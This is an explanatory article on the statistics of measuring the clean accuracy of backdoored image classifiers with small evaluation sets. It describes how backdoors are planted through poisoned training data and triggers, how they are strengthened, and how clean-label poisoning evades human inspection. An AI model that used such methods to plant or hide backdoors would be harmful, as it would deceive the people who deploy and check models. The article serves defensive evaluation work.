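# How reliably a small clean evaluation set measures the clean accuracy of a backdoored model

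## The clean-accuracy check and what it is meant to estimate

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that someone has trained or altered to behave normally on ordinary inputs but to give an output of the attacker's choosing on inputs that contain a trigger, a particular pattern or feature such as a sticker in a photograph. The risk exists largely because few people train large models from scratch. They pay a cloud service to do the training or download a finished model from a public repository, and either way a stranger has controlled the weights (the numbers that determine what the model does). The defender, who must decide whether to use, repair or reject the model, does not know the trigger or even whether there is one. Defenders usually have a small set of trusted, correctly labelled, trigger-free examples, so they can run the model on these and measure the share it gets right.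 This share is an estimate of the model's accuracy on other trigger-free inputs, and with a few hundred examples it can be some way off.

The usual example of a backdoor is a stop sign misclassified as a speed-limit sign. In *BadNets*, one of the papers that introduced the attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked with 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, which a classifier had to sort into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They made copies of stop-sign images with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and added them to the training data. The model classified 89.3% of ordinary images correctly, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. It also classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop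 sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The 89.3% is the model's clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that it gets right. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. Researchers commonly exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class from this rate, since that output would be correct for those inputs. For attackers who want any wrong answer, *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines the rate as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones, so an error in clean accuracy also affects the attack success rate. Both calculations need triggered inputs, which researchers have because they planted the backdoor themselves. A defender does not have them and so can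 measure only clean accuracy.

### The check

Gu and colleagues include the check in their threat model, which defines the parties and what each can do. A user sends a trainer a network design and training data, and the trainer sends back weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they accept the model only if its accuracy on a held-out validation set reaches a target. The target may come from the user's requirements or knowledge of the task, from the accuracy of a simpler model trained in-house, or from a service-level agreement. A malicious trainer may poison the training data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, but never sees the validation images.

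That last condition matters because an attacker who had the images could train on them, and the score would then be weak evidence of accuracy on new inputs. The condition can also be hard to meet. In the other scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the user downloads a model from a repository to adapt it to a new task. The user checks it on a private validation set if one is available, and otherwise on the public set associated with the model, which the attacker can also read.

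Liu and colleagues kept the rule that a user deploys a model only if its validation accuracy is satisfactory, for instance above a threshold in a service-level agreement. The validation examples are separate from the training data but come from the same distribution. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) describes a user who downloads a model from an online repository and tests it on a small, held-out clean set before deploying it. Veldanda and Garg assembled nine backdoored models for recognizing handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and faces. The models' clean accuracies ranged from 87.7% to 97.9%, and every trigger worked at least 90% of the time.

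*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes it as a standard assumption that the defender has a trusted clean set, kept out of training, for measuring clean accuracy and spotting anomalies. Yet clean accuracy is reported for only about 48% of the defences at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences, while attack success rate is reported for about 65% and 80% respectively.

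Passing the check is not evidence that a model is free of backdoors, because the attacker's first aim is to pass it. Gu and colleagues say that validation testing alone does not detect their attack. On handwritten digits, their backdoored models made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean images than the model without a backdoor, and sometimes fewer. One of their backdoored traffic-sign models, with a flower as its trigger, scored 90.2% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for the model without a backdoor, so even a defender with an unlimited supply of clean images would have accepted it.

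The check can limit how much clean accuracy an attacker gives up for a stronger attack. Gu and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in a US traffic-sign model by multiplying the weights that feed the neurons which fire only when the trigger is present, and then retrained each strengthened version on Swedish signs. A Swedish model without the backdoor had a clean accuracy of 72.7%. The backdoored model, before any strengthening, classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. Multiplying the weights by 10 changed these figures to 71.3% and 49.7%, and multiplying by 100 changed them to 59.4% and 30.8%. A user who required a clean accuracy of 72.7% would reject every strengthened version. But the mildest version falls only 1.4 points short, and whether a user can detect a gap of that size depends on how many images they have.

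### Three accuracies under one name

The running example is a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier whose true clean accuracy is exactly 93%, tested by a defender with 500 clean images. Nobody knows the true figure for a real model, but assuming one here shows how far the defender's estimate can be from it. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and is the dataset that Abad and colleagues found most often in defence papers. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, put six different backdoors into CIFAR-10 classifiers. Before any repair, the clean accuracies ranged from 93.6% to 94.8% and the attack success rates from 93% to 100%. In their main comparison, the defender has 500 clean images. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset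 Separation*, report clean accuracies between 88.6% and 93.7% for eleven attacks on the same dataset.

The defender's 500 images are the evaluation set. They may be only part of the withheld pool, which is all the labelled clean data not used to train the model. Suppose the pool holds 5,000 images. The counts of correct answers in the table are invented but ordinary for a model of this quality.

| Quantity | Symbol | Definition | Running case |
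|---|---|---|---|
| Measured clean accuracy | *m* | Right answers on the *n* examples of the evaluation set, divided by *n* | 471 of 500, or 94.2% |
| Pool accuracy | *q* | Right answers on all *N* examples of the withheld pool, divided by *N* | 4,640 of 5,000, or 92.8% |
| True clean accuracy | *p* | Probability that the model is right on a new trigger-free input from the intended distribution | 93% |

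The defender sees only the 94.2% accuracy measured on the 500 images, which is 1.2 points above the model's true clean accuracy. The 500-image result is 1.4 points higher than the accuracy on the full pool of 5,000 images, and the pool accuracy is 0.2 points below the true value. Testing on all 5,000 images would have given the defender a much closer estimate, but not the true value.

The quantity worth estimating is *p*, because a model in use receives new inputs rather than those in an existing pool. The "intended distribution" refers to the inputs on which the defender means to use the model, which may not resemble those in the dataset.

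Papers on backdoors use "clean accuracy" for more than one of these quantities. Xu and colleagues define it as a probability over the distribution of clean data, which is *p*. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the percentage of clean test data that the model classifies correctly, which is closer to *q* because it is a share of a finite collection. In that paper, the defender verifies and repairs the model with a small validation set, while the researchers compute the results on a separate test set that stands in for inputs after deployment. The defender therefore never sees the clean accuracy in such a results table, and a reader who uses it to estimate what the defender would measure is assuming that *m* and *q* agree.

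The same ambiguity arises in testing language models. *New Report*, a February 2026 web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy because the choice of benchmark questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. NIST's examples come from 22 language models and don't involve backdoors, but the distinction applies whenever someone uses a score from a sample to draw conclusions beyond that sample.

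### Decisions that rest on the figure

Gu and colleagues had in mind the decision whether to accept the model. Suppose a service-level agreement requires 92% accuracy, which on 500 images means at least 460 correct answers. The classifier in the running case should pass, since its true clean accuracy is 93%, and it does pass with 471 correct answers. On a different 500 images, the same model could have made twelve more mistakes, scored 459 and failed.

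A defender may also use the figure to decide when to stop repairing a model. Repair means changing the model to remove a backdoor, for example by pruning (disabling some of its neurons) or fine-tuning (a short round of further training). Wu and Wang describe the usual aim as removing the backdoor behaviour while keeping the accuracy on clean samples. These goals conflict, so the defender needs a rule for when to stop. Liu and colleagues prune until validation accuracy drops below a preset threshold, and Xu and colleagues end fine-tuning early if clean accuracy falls too low.

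Clean accuracy is also used to choose between several repaired versions of the same model. Veldanda and colleagues retrain the suspect model on clean images with random noise added, trying different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and amounts of noise. Stronger settings are more likely to remove the backdoor but also do more damage. Their rule is to discard every version that has lost more than 3 points of clean accuracy, then take the highest remaining learning rate and, among the versions at that rate, the one with the most noise. In their worked example, with 30 versions, the original model had 91.34% clean accuracy, so the floor was 88.34%. The selected version had 88.46%, only 0.12 points above the floor, and the other five versions at its learning rate fell below it. On an evaluation set of 500 images, each image counts for 0.2 points, so one more wrong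 answer would have changed the choice to a version with a lower learning rate.

### Standard error and bias

If many defenders each tested the running-case classifier on 500 images drawn at random from the same source, one might count 471 right answers, another 459 and another 466. The standard error is the typical distance between one defender's measured accuracy and the average across all of them. It comes only from which images each defender happened to draw, and it shrinks as the sets get larger.

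Bias is the error that remains when the results are averaged. If the images are a random draw from the intended distribution, and neither the attacker nor the defender has fitted the model to them, the results average 93% and there is no bias. If the source contains only sharp, well-lit pictures, and the model is right on 95% of those, the results will scatter around 95%. Giving every defender 5,000 images instead of 500 would make the results agree more closely, but they would still be about 2 points too high. Results can also be too high if the attacker trained on a public validation set that the defender uses for the check, or if the defender has already used the images to repair the model.

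A defender can estimate the standard error fairly well from the evaluation results alone, but can't detect bias that way. A score of 475 correct out of 500 could come from representative images or from easy ones. To judge the bias, the defender has to know where the images came from and what anyone has done with them since.

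## How the defender's set differs from the full withheld pool

The error in the defender's figure is the sum of two differences:

*m* − *p* = (*m* − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)

In the running case, *m* − *q* is 1.4 points and *q* − *p* is −0.2 points, so the defender's figure is 1.2 points too high. The first difference depends on which of the 5,000 withheld images the defender holds, and the second depends on how all 5,000 compare with the inputs the model will receive in use. Chance contributes to both, and bias can too. A defender who takes equal numbers of images from common and rare classes can make *m* very different from *q*. If there are labelling mistakes throughout the pool, *q* itself is wrong, and testing on all 5,000 images won't reveal the problem.

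### How many clean examples defenders have

Papers on repair usually give the defender between a hundred and a few thousand clean examples. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 defences against 12 attacks and gave the fine-tuning defences 5% of the training data. That is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, about 1,960 for GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and 5,000 for Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also used 5%. Other defences need less. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reported that defences usually require fewer than 1,000 examples, and tested five of them with sets of 100 or 1,000.

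TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, ran competitions in which NIST trained models, some with backdoors, and outside teams tried to detect or repair the backdoored ones. In the first detection round, the models sorted synthetic street signs into five classes. According to NIST's *image classification jun2020*, each model came with 100 example images per class, or 500 in all. For the second round, *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) reports 10 or 20 images per class and 5 to 25 classes, which works out to between 50 and 500 images per model.

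TrojAI set no standard number of examples for the teams that repaired models in its mitigation rounds. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes an evaluator who trains the models and holds back one set of clean data and another of triggered data. The evaluator may also give the teams examples, clean or poisoned (altered by the attacker), with or without labels, and "in any quantity or none at all", depending on how hard the round is meant to be. The public record of the June 2024 image round, in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, lists 288 models but does not give a number of clean examples.

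In that round, a team from the research institute SRI used 300 clean reference images. Its method compares the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the reference images, and rejects inputs that appear to carry a trigger. On an earlier TrojAI dataset, the method correctly accepted or rejected 81% of inputs with one reference image, 87% with ten, 89% with 100 and 90% with 300.

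| Clean examples | Where | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | SRI's method, in a test of smaller reference sets | Rejecting triggered inputs |
| 50 to 500 | TrojAI detection round 2 | Detecting backdoored models |
| 100 | A detector of poisoned images tested by Zeng and colleagues | Detecting poisoned images |
| 300 | SRI's method in its standard form | Rejecting triggered inputs |
| 500 | Wu and Wang's main comparison | Repair |
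| 500 | TrojAI detection round 1 | Detecting backdoored models |
| 1,000 | Two removal methods tested by Zeng and colleagues | Repair |
| 2,500 | Wu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 | Repair |
| 5,000 | Wu and colleagues, on Tiny ImageNet | Repair |
| 10,000 | The CIFAR-10 test set | Evaluation |

Only the last row is an evaluation set. As in Veldanda and colleagues' paper, the researchers measure clean accuracy on a separate test set that the defender doesn't have. TrojAI has the same arrangement. Its main score for a repair is the fraction of the attack success rate removed times the fraction of clean accuracy preserved, and the evaluator computes both on the holdout sets.

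The small numbers in the table are good evidence of how many clean examples researchers expect a defender to have, but they don't show that a defender can measure accuracy with that many. Using ten images raised the accuracy of SRI's method from 81% to 87%, but accuracy measured on ten images can only change in steps of 10 percentage points.

### How defenders obtain clean examples

In the simplest case, the defender's set is a random draw from the withheld pool. Every image then has the same chance of being chosen, and *m* equals *q* on average. Most formulas for margins of error also assume a random draw.

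Many published sets contain equal numbers of examples from each class. The 1,000-image sets that Zeng and colleagues selected from CIFAR-10 have 100 images per class, and TrojAI's example images are also balanced by class. Balancing doesn't change the average score on CIFAR-10, because its classes are all the same size, but it can change the score a lot on collections where some classes are much bigger than others.

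A defender who has the training data but doesn't trust it can try to pick out the clean part by eye or with an algorithm. The model has already trained on these images, so they aren't part of the withheld pool, and it will usually score higher on them than on new images. A defender with no access to the original data can take photographs, download images from the web or produce them with a generative model.

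Wei and colleagues sort such sets by their relation to the model's training data. *Seen* data are examples the model was trained on, which a defender obtains by filtering the training set. *Unseen* data are examples it was not trained on, and these are *in-distribution* if they resemble the training data or *out-of-distribution* if they come from elsewhere. Wei and colleagues class synthetic images as out-of-distribution, although they concede that a good generator may produce images very close to the originals.

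The defender's set can be a random sample of the withheld pool only if it consists of unseen in-distribution data. Much of the literature uses other data. Wei and colleagues classify Wu and Wang's work, along with several other well-known repair methods, as using seen data, and Liu and colleagues' work as using unseen in-distribution data. The "500 clean images" given to the defender in two papers can therefore be different kinds of data that would produce different scores on the same model.

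### When the classes are in the wrong proportions

Suppose that 90% of a pool of traffic signs are common signs, which the model classifies with 97% accuracy, and 10% are rare signs, which it classifies with 70% accuracy. The pool accuracy is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 70% = 94.3%

A defender who collects as many rare signs as common ones will on average measure

0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 70% = 83.5%

The defender's set underestimates clean accuracy by 10.8 points, even though each image is a fair example of its class and has the right label. For two classes, the bias is the error in the share of common signs multiplied by the gap in accuracy between common and rare signs, here (0.5 − 0.9) × (97 − 70) = −10.8. The bias is zero if the proportions are right or if the model is equally accurate on both classes.

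The defender can correct the score without any new images. Say the evaluation set has 100 common signs, of which the model gets 97 right, and 100 rare signs, of which it gets 70 right. The raw score is 167 out of 200, or 83.5%. The correction computes the accuracy of each class separately and then weights it by the share of that class in the pool:

estimate = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> × (*k*<sub>c</sub> / *n*<sub>c</sub>)

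Here *w*<sub>c</sub> is the share of class *c* in the pool, *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of images of that class in the evaluation set, and *k*<sub>c</sub> is the number that the model gets right. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 70%, which is 94.3% again.

The defender needs to know each class's weight, which should be its expected share in use if that differs from its share in the pool. An error in the weights has a fairly small effect. If rare signs make up 15% of the model's inputs in use, the true accuracy is just under 93%, and a defender who assumed 10% gets an estimate 1.35 points too high, much less than an error of 10.8 points. But reweighting can't correct for differences within a class. If all the rare signs in the set are clean and sunlit, the 70% accuracy measured on them may be too high.

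Reweighting cannot correct for a class with no examples. A random set of 50 images has about a 60% chance of missing a class that makes up 1% of the pool. Drawing an equal number of images from each class prevents this, and is a reasonable way to build a small set as long as the defender reweights the result.

Gaps between classes are common in practice, though usually smaller than 27 points. Zeng and colleagues trained ordinary models and reported their accuracy overall and on the class they later used as the attacker's target. The CIFAR-10 model scored 95.3% overall and 93.5% on dogs. The GTSRB model scored 97.6% overall and 99.5% on "keep right" signs. The model for a ten-class part of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) scored 86.0% overall and 92.0% on the target class.

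An attack can widen such a gap. In a test with false labels but no trigger, Zeng and colleagues relabelled some cats as dogs, so that one in six training images labelled "dog" was a cat. The model's overall accuracy fell by 3.6 points to 91.8%, and its accuracy on dogs fell by 9.7 points to 83.8%. A defender whose set happened to contain too few dogs would have underestimated the damage.

### When the images come from somewhere else

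Wei and colleagues tested how much the source of the clean images affects a repair. They trained backdoored models on 95% of a dataset's training images and reserved the other 5%. They repaired the models with sets of equal size from different sources. For CIFAR-10, these were the reserved images, clean images from the model's own training data, images with altered brightness, synthetic images from generative models, and "external" photographs from ImageNet, reduced to CIFAR-10's image size. They used seven attacks and seven repair methods and ran the comparison five times.

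The table shows clean accuracy in percent after repair, for CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor. The methods include Wu and Wang's pruning, plain fine-tuning, and FT-SAM, which is fine-tuning toward weights that still work well when slightly changed. NPD adds neurons that counteract the backdoor, and SAU fine-tunes the model on artificial triggers so that it stops responding to them.

| Repair method | Reserved | Brightness | Synthetic | External |
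|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 89.0 | 86.9 | 88.4 | 82.7 |
| NPD | 87.9 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 84.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.7 | 88.2 | 86.2 | 76.4 |
| FT-SAM | 90.2 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 79.7 |
| SAU | 86.8 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 79.9 |

Every method lost accuracy with external photographs, from 3.5 points for NPD to 12.3 for plain fine-tuning. The backdoor was removed in every case, with an attack success rate no higher than 3.3%, so the extra loss of accuracy didn't come with noticeably better removal. Brightness changes and synthetic images usually reduced accuracy less, and SAU worked better with them than with the reserved images.

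Across the full set of comparisons, clean images from the model's own training data preserved the most accuracy. But they sometimes left the backdoor in place, as when Wei and colleagues used plain fine-tuning against an attack that blends a faint trigger into the whole image.

Clean accuracy could fall very low on harder datasets. FT-SAM with synthetic images left a backdoored Tiny ImageNet model with 15.4% clean accuracy, whereas Wu and colleagues report 57.8% after ordinary training for the network design that Wei and colleagues mainly used. SRI's TrojAI team saw a similar but smaller effect in a version of its method that corrects the model's internal activity rather than rejecting inputs. Backdoored models kept a clean accuracy of 97.2% with 300 reference images from the right domain and 90.2% with 300 from another.

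These experiments measure the harm done by repairing a model with unsuitable images, not the error in a score on those images. The 76.4% is the accuracy of a model after fine-tuning on external photographs damaged it. If a defender had only tested the model on those photographs, without fine-tuning it, the score might have been too low by a few points or by many. Wei and colleagues show that the model's internal features for synthetic and external images are far from those for its training images. It would be surprising if this didn't affect accuracy, but the size of the effect has to be inferred.

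The proposed remedy for unsuitable repair data would be harmful in an evaluation set. It changes the pixels of each image slightly, in 100 steps, to make the backdoored model more likely to classify the image correctly. Adjusting external photographs this way raised accuracy after plain fine-tuning on them from 76.4% to 85.1%. But if a defender tested the original backdoored model on the adjusted images, the score would be very weak evidence of its accuracy on new inputs, because the images had been edited to help that model classify them correctly.

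Direct evidence on how changing the source of the test data affects a score comes from models without backdoors. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but the models that did best on the old sets still tended to do best on the new ones.

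*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to a flaw in how Recht and colleagues chose the new images. Recht and colleagues had asked several people whether each candidate image matched its label, then picked images with about the same rate of agreement as the originals. With only a few people per image, the measured rate is noisy. The candidates were on the whole less clear than the original ImageNet pictures, so an unusually large share of those with high measured agreement had reached it by luck. The new set was therefore harder than intended. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

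Experts who set out to copy a dataset can end up with accuracy measurements that are several points off, so a defender who downloads a few hundred pictures from the web should expect an error at least as large. The ranking result suggests that such pictures may still be good enough to tell a better model from a worse one, though Recht and colleagues compared independently trained models rather than repaired versions of the same backdoored model.

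A close match between the defender's set and the withheld pool is useful only if the pool resembles the inputs the model will get. Suppose the defender in the running case wants to classify pictures from a particular security camera, and the model is right on 88% of those. If the 500 images come from that camera, the accuracy measured on them will average 88%, which is the true clean accuracy for the intended use. Accuracy on the pool of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs will still be about 93%, which is 5 points too high for that use.

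### When the labels are wrong

A score is the share of answers that agree with the labels, so it goes wrong if the labels do. Let *e* be the share of examples with a wrong label. Among these, let *u* be the share on which the model gives the true class, which the scoring counts as an error, and *v* the share on which it gives the same wrong class as the label, which the scoring counts as correct. Then

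bias = *e* × (*v* − *u*)

and the bias can never be larger than *e*, in either direction.

The bias from wrong labels is usually negative. With 3% wrong labels, a model that gives the true class on 93% of the mislabelled images and matches the wrong label on 1% loses about 2.8 points, so the running-case model would average 90.2% instead of 93%. The bias can also be positive if the training labels contain the same mistakes. For example, the annotators of both the training data and the pool might have labelled every small van as a car. If the model copies that mistake on 90% of the mislabelled images and gives the true class on only 5%, then 3% wrong labels make its score about 2.6 points too high.

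In both cases, the defender's set and the full pool agree. If the defender's 500 images are a random draw from a pool with 3% wrong labels, then about 3% of the 500 have wrong labels too. Both *m* and *q* come out near 90.2%, which is nearly 3 points off, so testing on the whole pool would wrongly reassure the defender.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with about 6% wrong in the ImageNet validation set and about 0.5% in the CIFAR-10 test set. The errors they found can therefore change a model's measured accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points on ImageNet and about half a point on CIFAR-10, where the effect is small compared with the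 other problems in this section.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed the remaining errors of some of the best ImageNet models by hand and concluded that nearly half were not errors.

A small set is easier to check for label errors, since one person can check 500 labels in an afternoon. The checker should look at every image, including those the model apparently got right. If they check only the apparent mistakes, their corrections can raise the score but never lower it, and they will miss the images where the model's prediction matches a wrong label.

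### When some of the examples are poisoned

If the defender picks clean examples out of data that an attacker may have altered, some poisoned ones may be included by mistake. Zeng and colleagues tested how much this harms defences that rely on such sets. A detector of poisoned images caught 99.95% of them when it was given 100 clean images, but only 3.1% when one of the 100 was poisoned. One method of removing backdoors reduced the attack success rate to 12.6% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 81.8% when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned. SRI's correction method was less affected. Five poisoned images among its 300 raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 25.7% and didn't change clean accuracy.

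Zeng and colleagues then asked whether people can find the poisoned images. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poisoned by a different method, and hired 48 people from three data-labelling companies, three for each set. The results depended heavily on whether the attack changed the labels:

- Where the attacker had only changed labels, the inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images.
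- Where the attacker had added a trigger and also changed the label, as in BadNets, they missed about 11%.
- Where the attacker had altered the picture slightly and left the label alone, they missed more than 86%, which is close to guessing.

The inspectors also threw out 9.1% of the clean images. At these average rates, if 100 of 1,000 images were poisoned with BadNets, inspectors would pass about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones, so about 1.3% of the inspected set would be poisoned. For attacks that leave the labels unchanged, the poisoned share would be about 9.5%.

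Existing algorithms were not reliable either. They did much worse than people on attacks that changed labels. On attacks that altered only the picture, most did better than people, but some still did worse than random selection. Zeng and colleagues used several algorithms to select 100 supposedly clean images from the attacker's target class. With a BadNets attack, random selection would have given 66.7% clean images, while picking the images closest to the class average gave 63%. With Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels alone, none of the 100 images that one method selected were clean, although 90% of the images in the class were.

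*META-SIFT* proposes its own selection method, also called Meta-Sift. It looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other, on the theory that poisoned images don't fit the pattern of the clean ones. A small network gives each image a weight based on the size of the model's error on it. The method repeats this on randomly cropped, rotated and blurred versions and keeps the images with the highest average weight in each class. In all 12 attack settings on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images it selected contained no poisoned ones. The defences tested worked about as well with these images as with images known to be clean. For instance, one detector caught 88.5% of BadNets images with the selected set, 89.3% with a clean set and 44.9% with a random one.

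The selected images would still make a poor evaluation set, because the model has already trained on them and the method tends to select easy images, on which the model's error is small. Human inspectors may introduce a milder form of the same bias if the clean images they discard are mostly blurred or unusual. If the running-case model has an overall accuracy of 93% but is right on only 70% of the discarded images, it must be right on about 95.3% of the rest. The inspected set would then overstate the model's accuracy by about 2.3 points, even with no poisoned images in it. That inspectors discard harder images is a guess, because Zeng and colleagues report how many clean images the inspectors rejected but not which ones.

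Poisoned images left in the defender's set can raise the measured accuracy slightly. Suppose that 25 of the defender's 500 images, or 5%, carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and that the model has 93% clean accuracy and a 97% attack success rate. On average, it classifies 441.75 of the 475 clean images correctly and gives the attacker's label to 24.25 of the 25 poisoned ones, which also count as correct. The total is 466, or 93.2%, which is 0.2 points above the clean accuracy and too small a difference to notice.

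Now suppose a repair leaves clean accuracy at 93% and reduces the attack success rate to 1%. The model still gets 441.75 clean images right, but it now gives the poisoned images their true class, and the scoring counts nearly all of these answers as wrong. The total scored as correct is 442, or 88.4%. The accuracy the defender measures falls by 4.8 points, although clean accuracy has not changed.

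Veldanda and colleagues' rule is to discard any repaired version that has lost more than 3 points. A defender who followed it would discard the successful repair but keep one that did nothing, which would score 93.2%.

Careful inspection might leave 1.3% of the set poisoned. The false drop would then be about 1.2 points, which could still tip a close decision. Attacks that don't change the labels should distort the score less, even though inspectors miss most of their poisoned images. The backdoored model gets nearly all of these images right, and a repaired model should do about as well on them as on other images, say 93%. Even if they make up 9.5% of the set, the false drop is only about 0.7 points, unless the attacker's changes also make the pictures harder to recognize. These attacks can still ruin a repair.

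### Bias and chance in one figure

A defender often has to choose between a small set from a good source and a larger one from a doubtful source. The standard way to compare them is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between the estimate and the truth over many possible draws:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the square of the standard error. The formula follows from splitting each error *m* − *p* into the difference between *m* and its mean and the difference between that mean and *p*. Squaring the sum and averaging it over many draws eliminates the cross term, because the differences between *m* and its mean average to zero.

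The source of sharp, well-lit pictures described above has a bias of 2 points. With 500 such pictures the standard error is about 1 point, so the mean squared error is 4 + 0.95, and its square root, the typical error, is 2.2 points. With 5,000 pictures the variance falls to a tenth but the squared bias is still 4, so the typical error is still 2.0 points. A random draw of 500 images from the intended distribution has a typical error of 1.1 points, much lower than that of the larger biased set.

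The source matters less when the set has very few images. With 50 images, the typical error is 3.7 points for the well-lit source and 3.6 points for a random draw, because chance contributes more error than the bias does. As the set grows, the random draw's error keeps shrinking, while the well-lit source's error never falls below 2 points. A random draw of about 163 images does as well as an unlimited number of well-lit ones.

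## How sample size limits the estimate

Even if a defender's images come from a good source, are correctly labeled and include no poisoned ones, the measured accuracy depends on which images happen to be in the set. With 500 images, this chance variation typically moves the score by about 1 percentage point. The defender can calculate the size of the variation in advance because the score comes from counting correct answers.

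### The standard error of a count

Give an image a score of 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. For a random image from the intended distribution, the score is 1 with probability *p*, so its average value is also *p*. Its variance is the average squared distance from *p*:

*p* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*) × *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

If the images are independent draws, the variances of their scores add up, and the number of right answers among *n* images has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The measured accuracy *m* is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

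standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In the running case, the number of right answers has a variance of 500 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 32.55, so the standard error is 5.7 images, or 1.14 percentage points. The expected number of right answers was 465 and the defender counted 471, which is about one standard error too high, a common deviation.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores follows the bell-shaped normal distribution more and more closely as their number grows. A normally distributed quantity lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time, which gives the usual 95% margin. For a model with a true clean accuracy of 93%:

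| Examples | Expected errors | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 8.07 | 15.8, unusable |
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.61 | 7.1, unusable |
| 100 | 7 | 2.55 | 5.0, rough |
| 250 | 17.5 | 1.61 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 35 | 1.14 | 2.2 |
| 2,500 | 175 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 700 | 0.26 | 0.5 |

With 51 or fewer images, 93% plus the margin is more than 100%, so the first two margins are unusable. At 100 images, the model makes only about seven errors, which is too few for the error count to be close to normally distributed.

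Halving the margin takes four times as many images, because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*. The margin also depends on the accuracy. With 500 images, the standard error is 0.44 points for a model that is right 99% of the time and 2.24 points for one that is right half the time. For the accuracy on a single class, *n* is the number of images in that class. A defender with 500 images spread evenly over ten classes has 50 per class, so a class accuracy near 93% has a standard error of 3.6 points.

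Under the service-level agreement that requires 92% accuracy, a test on 500 images would fail a model whose true accuracy is 93% about 17% of the time and pass one at 91% about 24% of the time. On 2,500 images, these chances fall to about 2% and 4%.

### Intervals for small sets and high scores

The defender doesn't know *p*, so the usual method puts the measured accuracy in its place:

*m* ± 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*) / *n*)

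This is the normal interval, or Wald interval. It is supposed to be a 95% confidence interval, meaning that if many defenders each computed one from their own random images, 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The share that actually contain it is called the interval's coverage.

If a defender tests ten images and the model gets them all right, *m* is 100%, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The running-case model, which is wrong on 7% of inputs, would get all ten right 48% of the time.

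The normal interval is also unreliable when the score is below 100%. A lucky set gives a measured accuracy *m* that is too high, which also makes the estimated standard error too small and the interval too narrow. For a model with 93% accuracy, adding up the probabilities of the counts whose "95%" interval contains the true accuracy gives a coverage of 51% with 10 images, 87% with 50, 92% with 100 and 94% with 500. Most of the misses overestimate the accuracy. With 100 images, the whole interval is above the true accuracy 7.4% of the time and below it only 1.0% of the time, so the normal interval tends to make a model look safer to accept than it is.

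The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate value of *p* instead of from *m*. It contains every *p* for which the measured accuracy would be within 1.96 standard errors:

|*m* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*. Its two solutions are the ends of the interval, with *z* = 1.96:

(*m* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

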